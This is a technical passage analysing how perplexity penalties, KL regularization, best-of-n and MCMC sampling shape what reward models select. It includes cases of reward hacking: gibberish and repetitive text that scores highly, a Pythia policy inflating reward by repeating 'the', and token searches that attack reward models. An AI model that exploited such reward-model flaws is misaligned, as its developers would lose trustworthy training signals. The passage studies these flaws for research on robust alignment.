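The reference model may also take the user's prompt x as input, so that each probability becomes p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). The one-word answer "Paris" is highly predictable after a question about the capital of France, but it is an unlikely start to a text without that question. Conditioning on the prompt therefore avoids penalizing a good short answer and penalizes fluent text that ignores the question.

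Conditioning the perplexity penalty on the prompt also reduces the penalty for copying the prompt. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) examined the most predictable stretches of generated text and found that some repeat the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found a reward model that gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. For that reward model, copying would score better under a penalty conditioned on the prompt than under one that ignored it.

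### Why predictable text isn't necessarily natural

All these versions of the penalty assume that more predictable text is more natural. This holds when the alternative is a random string, but it fails for the most predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They compared the perplexity of these continuations with that of human text and counted how many continuations ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

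| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search: always take the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search: keep the 16 most probable partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling: draw each token at its given probability | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling: draw only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

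The methods that aim for high probability produced text far more predictable than human writing, and much of it was stuck in loops because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues saw this feedback effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

Repeating gibberish can therefore give it a low perplexity. Suppose a 20-token nonsense phrase has a cross-entropy of 11 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.1 nats per token afterwards. Repeated until it fills 2,048 tokens, it has a mean cross-entropy of 0.21 and a perplexity of 1.2, well below human text. The strings that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found were repetitive too. If the repeats were close enough to exact, the cross-entropy of 10 assumed earlier for these strings would be much too high. A string with a higher reward and a lower cross-entropy than a good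 answer would have a higher penalized score than that answer at every λ.

Researchers disagree about why the most probable text is unnatural. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the standard training objective, which they say makes models assign too much probability to repeats and frequent words. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row.

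Meister and colleagues use a coin example to show that the problem can occur even with a perfect reference model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice nobody sees 100 heads. The results people do see belong to what information theorists call the typical set, the sequences whose average negative log-probability is close to its expected value, the entropy. For this coin the entropy is 0.67 nats per flip. The average for 100 heads is only 0.51, so that sequence is too predictable to be typical. A search with a large λ likewise looks for the most probable text, which is too predictable to be typical.

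For text, Meister and colleagues propose a stricter condition that applies to every word. A word's negative log-probability should be close to its expected value under the model at that point, which is low after "the United States of" and high at the start of a story. They found that human text tends to meet this condition. A search could penalize distance from this expected value, in either direction, instead of cross-entropy itself. The penalty would catch both random strings and loops that are more predictable than expected. It would miss a loop once the model gave the loop's continuation a probability near one, because the actual and expected values would then both be near zero.

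The evidence that this condition improves text is modest. When Meister and colleagues generated stories with it, human ratings averaged 4.13 to 4.15, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for other sampling methods and 4.12 for the human originals. There is more support for the broader pattern, in which quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies that found this pattern, one of which places the peak near the entropy of human text. The paper also proves that in large samples from a model trained with RLHF, average reward trades off against average log-probability under the model before that training. A perplexity penalty can therefore lead to lower reward even when every text involved is readable.

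High probability harms short texts less than long ones. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searches for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, from translation and story-completion models. According to *Making the Most of your Model*, these outputs were generally good and did not simply become repetitive instead of empty. EPO's texts are also short, at 12 tokens, so its published results probably understate how repetitive a strongly penalized answer of several hundred tokens would be.

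Perplexity remains an unreliable measure of fluency even with more recent language models. Macocco and colleagues compared it with fluency ratings from a large language model, whose judgements agreed reasonably well with their own on about 1,200 texts. They found that repetition and length distort perplexity, and that a much simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, tracked fluency better. A ten-word sentence repeated ten times scores at most 0.1, however predictable it is. Adding this ratio to the penalized objective would take little computation, but it would also penalize long texts, which naturally reuse common words.

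Even when it doesn't loop, machine prose tends to have lower perplexity than human prose. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, machine-written samples had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2, compared with 40.0 for human-written ones, although the two ranges overlap a lot. In *Voice Under Revision*, perplexity fell when three AI systems rewrote personal narratives, from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. So if the answer a reward model scores highest in a penalized search sounds like a chatbot, the penalty may account for part of that style.

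### Predictability as a reward in a deployed system

Developers also use this term when they train language models against a reward model. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a feature of Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests further edits to an image the user has just made. They trained their reward model on clicks, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to score suggestions that users chose above ones the users had probably seen and skipped. They report that this score alone was "easy to exploit", since malformed, long or repetitive suggestions could still score well.

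The training procedure therefore adds other rewards, including the mean log-probability of the output under a fixed fine-tuned model that sees the same image and request. This reward is −H(y) conditioned on the prompt, so it acts as a perplexity penalty. Its weight is 0.3, compared with 1.0 for the click score. Before the rewards are added together, each is rescaled by its standard deviation across eight outputs for the same request. The weights therefore apply to standard deviations instead of points and nats, so there is no need to choose a new λ for every reward scale. A separate KL term also keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model.

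In a stress test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the log-probability reward and a reward for diversity, leaving the click score as the only learned signal. The click score kept rising, and after 160 steps the policy was giving almost the same generic suggestion for nearly every image. With all the rewards in place, 54.3% of suggestions recurred across images, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 57.3%. But the test removed two rewards at once, so it can't show how much the log-probability term contributed. The fine-tuned model's rate suggests that it found generic suggestions fairly probable, so the term would probably not have penalized them much.

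Another of their comparisons shows a limit of the log-probability reward. Redundancy within each list of suggestions rose from 17.2% to 28.1% with that reward, the click score, a format check and a length reward all active. It fell to 19.1% only when they added the diversity reward. The length reward was necessary for a similar reason. The click model scored the wordier version higher in all ten pairs of suggestions that differed only in padding, and training on preference alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters. A mean log-probability does little to prevent this, because padding with predictable words can leave the mean unchanged or raise it.

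## How does a KL penalty to a reference model select the winning text?

A perplexity penalty gives each text a fixed score, so one text scores highest. A KL penalty instead applies to a whole policy, and the best policy spreads its probability over many texts. An exact formula for this policy shows at which values of β one text becomes more probable than another, even though the reward model stays the same.

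### The optimal policy

As before, q is the policy's distribution and p the reference model's. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)),

which is the average reward minus β times KL(q‖p). The probabilities q(y) must also sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a standard device for constrained optimization. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

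r(y) − β · (log(q(y) / p(y)) + 1) + μ = 0.

Solving for q(y) gives the optimal policy, usually written π*:

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers write π_ref or π₀ for the reference model p.

The formula therefore multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. As with a perplexity penalty, only the differences between rewards matter, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

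Training algorithms often build the penalty into the reward of each sampled response, which becomes

r(y) + β · log p(y) − β · log q(y).

Under π*, this adjusted reward is the same for every text. If one text had a higher adjusted reward than the others, raising its probability q(y) could improve the objective, but it would also lower that text's adjusted reward. This keeps any single text from getting all the probability.

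### How this differs from a perplexity penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

−KL(q‖p) = (entropy of q) + (average of log p(y) under q).

The second part penalizes a text's total negative log-probability, much as a perplexity penalty does. The entropy part rewards variety. Without it, the best policy would always produce the single text that maximizes r(y) + β · log p(y). The entropy part spreads probability to other texts, but that text is still the most probable one under π*.

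For a text y of n tokens, log p(y) equals −n · H(y), where H(y) is the text's cross-entropy per token. So among texts of equal length, a perplexity-penalized search with λ = βn selects the text that is most probable under π*. At β = 0.1, λ is 1.2 for 12-token texts and 20 for 200-token texts.

The penalty applies to a text's total negative log-probability, so its effect on gibberish depends heavily on how repetitive the gibberish is. Suppose a good answer has a total of 400 nats, and a 2,048-token string of gibberish scores 16.16 points higher, as in Zhang, Huo and colleagues' results. If the string averaged 10 nats per token, its total would be 20,480 nats, and it would win only at β below about 0.0008. If it looped like the 20-token phrase in the perplexity example, its total would be about 423 nats, and it would win at any β below about 0.7.

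### Three texts with fixed rewards

Consider a prompt with only three possible responses. The reference model gives a plain answer a probability of 0.99, a flattering answer 0.01 and a string of gibberish 10^−30. The reward model gives them 1, 3 and 10 points. (The probabilities add up to slightly more than 1, but the excess is too small to affect the results.)

At β = 1, the plain answer has a weight of 0.99 × e^1 = 2.69, the flattering one 0.01 × e^3 = 0.20 and the gibberish 10^−30 × e^10, or about 2 × 10^−26. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the plain answer a probability of 93%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β.

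| β | Plain (reward 1) | Flattering (reward 3) | Gibberish (reward 10) | Average reward | KL from the reference model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 6.9% | almost 0 | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 35.5% | almost 0 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 99.6% | almost 0 | 2.99 | 4.56 |
| 0.12 | almost 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.02 | 4.73 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.97 | 68.8 |

With the same three rewards, a researcher who trained at β = 1 might conclude that the reward model scores plain answers highest, while one who trained at β = 0.2 might conclude that it scores flattery highest.

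The points at which the winner changes follow from the ratio of two texts' probabilities. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about reward hacking in image generators, states it in this form:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (p(a) / p(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the crossover value:

β = (r(a) − r(b)) / (log p(b) − log p(a)).

The flattering answer scores 2 points more than the plain one and is 99 times less probable under the reference model, so it becomes the winner when β falls below 2 / ln 99 = 0.435. The gibberish scores 7 points more than the flattering answer and is 10^28 times less probable, so it becomes the winner when β falls below 7 / ln(10^28) = 0.109. Like λ, β sets how many points of reward offset one nat of improbability.

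The second switch is much sharper than the first. As β falls from 0.12 to 0.1, the share of gibberish rises from 0.2% to 99.6% and the KL divergence from under 5 nats to almost 69. Anyone monitoring the KL divergence would notice the change, which can't be seen from the value of β alone.

Some developers instead adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This avoids the sudden jump but produces a mixture. With a limit of 20 nats, the best policy in the example writes gibberish about a quarter of the time and flattery the rest.

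### When the most probable text is not what the policy usually writes

Real reward models probably give similar scores to many similar strings. Suppose there are a million strings of gibberish, each with a reward of 10 and a probability of 10^−30. At β = 0.12, the policy writes one of them 99.95% of the time. The flattering answer gets the remaining 0.05%, which makes it about 460 times as probable as any particular string of gibberish.

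So at this β, a search for the most probable text under π* would return flattery, while almost every sample from π* would be gibberish. Each gibberish text is less probable than the flattery, but there are so many of them that together they hold almost all the probability. A perplexity-penalized search and a KL-regularized policy can therefore give different impressions of what a reward model favours, even with the same reference model and matching penalties.

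### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y) / β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In the three-text example, the prior odds of flattery to plainness are 1 to 99. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by e^2, or about 7.4, so flattery remains much less likely than plainness. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000.

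On this reading, fluency comes from the reference model, along with any preference for fluent text that the reward model happens to have. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since maximizing average reward gives no credit for variety.

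In ordinary Bayesian inference, however, the data determine how strong the evidence is, while here the researcher sets its strength by choosing β. One natural value under the Bradley–Terry model is β = 1, because π* then multiplies the prior odds of a over b by exp(r(a) − r(b)), which is exactly the model's odds that a person prefers a to b. At β = 0.1, π* multiplies the prior odds by the tenth power of that factor, as though ten separate comparisons had each provided the same evidence. β = 1 is not necessarily right for every purpose, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

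They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it. Reinforcement learning approximates π* by adjusting a network's weights, and it may fail. In the three-text example at β = 0.1, π* is almost entirely gibberish, but a policy that started as the reference model would have to write about 10^30 responses, on average, to produce the gibberish once. In practice it would learn to write the flattering text and keep writing it. A real policy might reach strange text through intermediate steps if each step raised the adjusted reward. Fluent text from a policy trained with a small β is therefore weak evidence that fluent text is optimal at that β.

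### Collapse despite the penalty

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy writes only a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference model gives every option a probability above zero, so does π*, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak. In the three-text example at β = 0.1, the plain answer keeps a probability of about 8 × 10^−10, so the policy would almost never write it.

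*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the target distribution is often concentrated, so successful training can itself cause a policy to collapse. Common causes of this concentration include low regularization strength and equal rewards.

In the ratio formula, the exponential factor is 1 when two texts have the same reward, so their ratio under π* equals their ratio under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model writes one flattering phrase nine times as often as another and the reward model scores them equally, the optimal policy also writes it nine times as often. Someone reading samples might wrongly attribute the phrase's higher frequency to the reward model, when it comes only from the reference model. When β is small, a tiny difference in reward can outweigh the reference model's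 probabilities. A gap of 0.1 points at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring text by e^5, or about 148, although under Bradley–Terry the same gap means that people would choose that text only about 52% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and it needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose another change, MARA, which defines a target distribution with several well-separated kinds of response.

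With a small KL penalty, training can also collapse onto a single response if the network can't represent the target policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which each response is either valid or invalid. The ideal policy would remove the invalid responses and leave the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged, but a real network may be unable to do this exactly. Suppose it can represent two policies. One produces varied responses, 99% of them valid, and is 1 nat from the reference model. The other always produces the same valid response and is 6 nats away. If a valid response earns 1 point, the average rewards after the penalty are 0.99 − β and 1 − 6β, so the repetitive policy scores higher when β is below 0.002. The paper presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction. A researcher would then get one polished response that mostly reflects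 the limits of the network.

### When a huge reward costs almost no KL

The three-text example has a maximum reward of 10. If much higher rewards are possible, the result depends on how quickly rewards become rarer as they increase. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating.

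How a KL penalty selects the winning text depends on the tail of the distribution of scores for the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. It is light-tailed if that chance falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for the normal distribution.

For heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach any average reward while staying as close as one likes to the reference model in KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy:

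1. Choose a high threshold t and find all responses that score above it.
2. Multiply the probabilities of these responses by a common factor, so that together they have a probability of c/t for some constant c.
3. Scale down all other responses so that the total remains 1.

The high-scoring responses now add at least c to the average reward, because they appear with probability c/t and score more than t. If S(t) is their original total probability, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t) / S(t)). The table gives its value for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

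| Chance that the reward exceeds t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t^−3, heavy | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e^−t, light | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| e^(−t²/2), lighter still | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy adds at least 10 points with almost no KL divergence by writing an extremely high-scoring response once in 100,000 times. With the two light tails, aiming for more extreme responses doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain. The closed-form optimum is also undefined for heavy tails, because the sum Z is infinite for every β.

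If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't be much better than the reference model, so the extra reward must come almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They reach a more favourable result when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average quality then grows without bound as the penalty weight β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty helps.

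But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error for mediocre responses is also normal, with twice the standard deviation of quality, while very good and very bad responses have no error. Selecting for extremely high scores then returns only mediocre responses, because only they can score far above their quality. Selection could favor gibberish for the same reason if the reward model makes its largest errors on gibberish. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence between error and quality to explain why quality can fall as reward rises (reward overoptimization) even in reward models that appear to be light-tailed.

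They also tested training on a reward with an artificially heavy tail. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a KL penalty that adjusted itself towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses used "the" a very large number of times and the reward passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

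### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two older reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, which was released in 2023. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for such strings were ambiguous, but they give this result less weight because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

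Random samples contain few extreme scores, so they also ran a token-swap search on Starling for 1,000 rounds. The best text it found scored about 2.57 points above the average for Llama's responses, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. If the text filled the search's 133-token limit, that is about −10 nats per token, far lower than for natural language.

Suppose a policy writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its average reward rises by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026 points. Its KL divergence is approximately

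0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

(The published formulas contain sign errors, but these corrected versions give the published results.) The trade is worthwhile only if β is below 0.026 / 13.35, or about 0.002. A policy that wrote only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses would use the same 13.35 nats and raise the average reward far more.

This suggests that a KL penalty would have kept Starling's policy away from the gibberish that the search found. Better gibberish may still exist, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Starling is also much older than the Skywork models on which Zhang, Huo and colleagues found strings scoring far above GPT-5's answers. They did not report how probable those strings are under a natural reference model, so we can't tell from the rewards whether the tail is heavy in the relevant sense.

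More recent evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion for ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that commonly used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so they created heavy tails artificially for one set of experiments. In another set, they attacked reward models by searching over tokens and found heavy-tailed rewards, which they attribute to weaknesses in the reward models. The same reward model may therefore give light-tailed scores to a chatbot's usual responses and extreme scores to text that a search can find.

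Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α above 1:

D_α(q‖p) = (1 / (α − 1)) · log Σ q(y)^α · p(y)^(1 − α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence. Higher orders penalize a policy much more for making a very improbable text common. In the three-text example, a policy that writes the gibberish 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model has a KL divergence of only 0.63 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 59.9 nats.

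The optimal policy under a Rényi limit drops every text that scores below some threshold t and weights the others by p(y) · (r(y) − t)^(1 / (α − 1)). At order 2, a text's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the gain in average reward even for some heavy tails. Their guarantee doesn't cover tails as heavy as the t^−3 example, because it requires the chance of a high reward to fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some θ above zero. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the extreme rewards and kept the reward closer to a separate measure of quality than KL did.

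### The same β can give fluent or unreadable text

Because β converts log-probability into units of reward, a value that works for one pair of models may not work for another. The reward gap between gibberish and GPT-5's answers was nearly twice as large on one Skywork model as on the other. If the differences in log-probability were equal, the β below which gibberish wins would also be nearly twice as large. Changing the reference model or the length of the responses would also change this threshold.

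In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write a preamble, a set of instructions that goes before a user's question. A second language model, whose weights stayed fixed, read the preamble and the question and wrote an answer. A third model scored the answer from 1 to 10, and that score was the reward for the preamble.

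The training loss compares two preambles for the same question. It is the square of

(difference in reward) − β · (difference in log(q / p)),

where q is the trained preamble writer and p is the same model before training. This loss is zero for every pair exactly when q equals π*. Alazraki and colleagues chose β = 0.03 by tuning a system in which Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, wrote both the preambles and the answers. To save computing time, they used the same value for two other systems. The judge was the same in all three, so the scale of the reward did not change.

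| Preamble writer | Answer writer | Average score before → after training | Typical preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R7B | 7.29 → 7.93 | Fluent advice on how to answer |
| Command R7B | Command R | 7.83 → 8.18 | Fluent advice on how to answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 → 8.22 | Repeated phrases, often not fluent |

One published preamble from the Llama system repeats a broken sentence about "a specific example" to the end. Another, written without access to the question, is a long run of apparently meaningless letters. The Llama system still averaged 8.19 in that setting, so unreadable preambles did not stop the answers from scoring well.

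The experiment shows that the same β, applied to the same kind of text and the same reward scale, can leave one model's writing readable and another's unreadable. It doesn't show that the judge scores gibberish highly, because the judge never saw the preambles and the answers remained fluent. The cause of the difference is unclear, since the Llama system changed both the preamble writer and the answer writer, and Alazraki and colleagues did not tune β separately for it.

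The formula for π* helps narrow down the explanations. At β = 0.03, one extra point from the judge offsets about 33 nats of improbability. The repeated sentence may have needed little reward, since a language model finds each further repetition easy to predict. The run of letters is harder to explain, because the judge's scale spans only 9 points, which can offset at most 300 nats. For a preamble at the 512-token limit, that is about 0.6 nats per token, and a particular string of random letters would probably far exceed that.

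The string is therefore unlikely to be the most probable text under π*. But an enormous number of similar strings could together have a large share of the probability, as the million strings of gibberish did in the earlier example. Once a text has begun with random letters, the reference model may also give more of them a higher probability, so the penalty would come mainly from the start. Alternatively, training may have ended far from π*. Comparing the preamble writer's probabilities with those of the original model would help distinguish these explanations, because under π* every preamble would have the same adjusted reward.

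## How does searching by sampling keep text natural?

Searching by sampling keeps text natural by limiting which texts the reward model scores. A language model writes every candidate, and the search uses the reward model only to choose among them. The search therefore cannot return a text that the language model never writes, however high its reward would be, whereas a high enough reward can outweigh a perplexity or KL penalty.

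### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n independent draws from the reference model. A response with probability p under the reference model appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01, 100 draws include the response 63% of the time. If p is 10^−30, a machine drawing a billion responses a second would take about 30 trillion years on average to draw it once.

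The table applies best-of-n to the three-text example from the discussion of the KL penalty. Its first row gives the reference model's own probabilities.

| n | Plain (reward 1) | Flattering (reward 3) | Gibberish (reward 10) | KL from the reference model, in nats | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 10^−30 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 2 × 10^−29 | 0.27 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 10^−28 | 2.27 | 3.62 |
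| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 10^−27 | 4.60 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 10^−24 | 4.61 | 12.82 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each result. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

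F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

All n draws must score no higher than y, which happens with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting F⁻(y)^n removes the cases in which every draw scores lower than y and y therefore never appears.

The formula depends on the order of the rewards but not their size. If the flattering answer scored 1.001 instead of 3, the numbers in the table would stay the same, but the share of flattery in the KL optimum at β = 0.2 would fall from 99.6% to 1%. If the gibberish scored a billion instead of 10, the table would again stay the same, but the KL optimum would be gibberish at any β below about 14 million.

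Best-of-n is therefore safe from huge errors on very rare text, but it treats a trivial difference in reward like a large one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.001 points means people would choose the higher-scoring answer 50.02% of the time. Best-of-1,000 would still return that answer almost every time.

Best-of-n also can't make any response, or any set of responses, more than n times as probable as it is under the reference model, whereas a KL penalty sets no such limit. The million strings of gibberish that took over the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.12 have a combined probability of 10^−24 under that model, so best-of-1,000 would return one of them with a probability of at most 10^−21.

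### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

Many papers give the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a model produces two outcomes with equal probability, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The last row of the table above has a similar gap, with a true divergence of 4.61 nats and a bound of 12.82.

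The bound is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most probable response. For long answers, δ is usually tiny, so the error is negligible. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the bound clearly overstates the divergence even when n is about 20.

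A larger n has an effect similar to a smaller β. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive an approximate conversion for the case in which the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Best-of-n then roughly matches the KL optimum with

β = σ / (√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))).

This gives 0.62σ at n = 16, 0.32σ at n = 1,000 and 0.24σ at n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples lower the equivalent β by only a quarter, so moving best-of-n further from the reference model takes many more samples. The conversion relies on strong assumptions, and it fails in the three-text example, where the rewards are far from normal. The conversion also shows that drawing more samples changes the distribution that best-of-n samples from, rather than bringing the result closer to a fixed target.

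Best-of-n achieves a high win rate for its KL divergence from the reference model. Its response outscores a single draw from that model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. In the examples that Beirami and colleagues examined, this win rate was close to the highest that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence. But win rate doesn't measure how much higher a response scores, so another policy with a similar win rate could have a much higher average reward if a few rare responses score far above the rest.

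### What counts as natural in a sample

Sampling largely avoids the loops that a strong perplexity penalty favours, because draws from a language model usually come from its typical set.

Selection can undo this advantage. If 0.22% of responses loop, as in Holtzman and colleagues' pure samples from GPT-2, and the reward model scores loops highest, then 1,000 draws will include at least one loop 89% of the time, and best-of-1,000 will return it. The same problem arises with any other common fault of the language model that the reward model scores highly. The search guarantees only that the reference model could plausibly have generated the text.

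Researchers also often change how the model samples, and each change adds a further prior. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012. A low temperature makes unusual wording much rarer among the candidates, so the reward model has fewer chances to select it.

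Truncation removes the least probable tokens altogether. Nucleus sampling does this, and so does top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable next tokens. The effect compounds over a text. If truncation removes 2% of the probability at each step, an untruncated sample of 200 tokens has only a 0.98^200 = 1.8% chance of avoiding every removed token. Truncation then excludes over 98% of the samples the model would otherwise have produced, including good answers that contain one surprising word.

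### Markov chain Monte Carlo: rewriting one response

Best-of-n discards everything it learns from its earlier draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead makes repeated random changes to one response and accepts or rejects them by a rule that leads to a chosen distribution. Faria and Smith use it in a method called QAlign, which works as follows:

1. Draw a first response from the language model.
2. Pick a position in the current response at random, with every position equally likely. Keep the tokens before it and let the language model write a new ending.
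3. Score the new response. Accept it with probability min(1, exp((r(new) − r(old)) / β) × length(old) / length(new)).
4. If the new response fails this test, record the old one again. Either way, return to step 2.

At β = 1, a new response that scores one point less than the old one and has the same length has a 37% chance of acceptance. If it is twice as long, the chance is 18%. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position and is not a preference for short answers. A particular position is less likely to be chosen in a long response than in a short one, so without the correction the chain would visit long responses too often.

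The language model's probabilities cancel out of QAlign's acceptance rule because the model itself writes the new endings, so it already proposes probable endings more often. QAlign can therefore run on a model that returns only text, without probabilities. The probabilities still cancel if the model samples at a lower temperature, but the lower-temperature model then takes the place of the reference model.

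After enough steps, the chain samples from p(y) · exp(r(y) / β), scaled to sum to 1. This distribution is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and QAlign samples from it without training. QAlign therefore has a fixed target, unlike best-of-n, and more computation brings its samples closer to that target.

However, the chain may need more steps than anyone can run before its samples match its target distribution. As in reinforcement learning with a small β, it may never reach the gibberish that dominates the target, so readable output doesn't prove that the target favors readable text.

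Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals on 128 practice problems. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on school mathematics and β = 0.5 for the general-purpose reward model of Tülu 3, an open family of language models. These values help the chain move between different responses. They weren't chosen for how natural they make the text, even though β determines how strongly the language model limits the result.

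QAlign also doesn't return the highest-scoring response it finds. For questions with a definite answer, it returns the answer that appears most often in the chain, and for open-ended tasks it returns the response that shares the most words with the others. With 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the average accuracy over five benchmarks was:

| Method | Uses the reward model? | Average accuracy |
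|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | 53.5% |
| Majority vote over ordinary samples | No | 62.3% |
| Majority vote weighted by exp(r / β) | Yes | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Yes | 67.1% |

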